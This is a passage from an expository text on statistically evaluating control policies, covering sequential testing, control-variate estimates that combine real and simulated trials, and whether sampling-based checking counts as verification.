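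Snyder and colleagues also applied Barnard's test, a standard comparison for a fixed number of trials, after every new result. Its false alarm rate rose above the permitted 5%. Their own test avoids this, but it gives no success rate for either policy. Vincent and colleagues prefer to bound each policy's success rate separately, because one policy can be clearly better than another while both are poor.

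### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Simulated runs can improve an estimate from real trials without the analyst having to trust the simulator. A standard statistical technique, the control variate, shows how. The analyst repeats each real trial in the simulator from the same starting condition and also runs the simulator many more times on its own. The estimate is

p̂ = x̄ + w · (ȳ_all − ȳ_matched)

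where x̄ is the success rate in the real trials, ȳ_matched the rate in the matched simulated runs and ȳ_all the rate in all the other simulated runs. The weight w is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst sets beforehand. If the simulator is too optimistic, the same error appears in both simulated rates and cancels on average. What remains is a correction for luck in the choice of starting conditions.

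How much this helps depends on how often a real trial and its simulated copy end differently. The table shows how many real trials alone would match the precision of 50 real trials combined with practically unlimited simulation, assuming a true success rate of 0.76 both in reality and in simulation.

| Share of matched pairs that disagree | Equivalent real trials, w = 1 | Equivalent real trials, best w |
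|---|---|---|
| 5% | 182 | 196 |
| 10% | 91 | 106 |
| 20% | 46 | 63 |
| 30% | 30 | 52 |

With w = 1, using a simulator that disagrees with reality in 30% of pairs gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator. Even a perfect simulator may not help if success depends on chance events during the run and not on the starting condition, because the outcomes of a matched pair are then unrelated and about 36% of pairs disagree. Simulation therefore saves the most real trials on tasks where the starting condition largely decides the outcome. These figures describe precision only, and a guaranteed interval from so few pairs would be wider. Snyder and colleagues consider real tests indispensable even where good simulators exist.

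### Whether a statistical claim counts as verification

Researchers use the word "verification" differently. Gros and colleagues present DSMC as a way to verify a network's behaviour, and their paper on PyDSMC calls evaluation by sampling "rigorous verification". Vincent and colleagues distinguish formal evaluation, which needs a model of the environment, from statistical testing, which they class as black-box validation. For Bacci and Parker, verifying a policy means showing that its failure probability is below a threshold from every start state.

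The case for the wider use is that the analyst states the property precisely, defines the chain mathematically and limits the chance of error in advance. Reducing that chance from 5% to one in a billion takes less than six times as many runs. At that level, an error is far more likely to come from a mistake in the model or in either program than from bad luck in the sample.

Critics can object that no number of runs can show that an event is impossible rather than rare, or extend a result from one start state to all of them. Meggendorfer and colleagues make a similar point, noting that a die that shows the same face a million times in a row could still be fair. This objection is decisive against claims that a crash is impossible or that a bound holds throughout a continuous region. It has little force against a claim such as "at most 0.01 from this start", where a sound method with a small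 κ gives about as much assurance as a numerical solver, and the remaining doubt is about the model.
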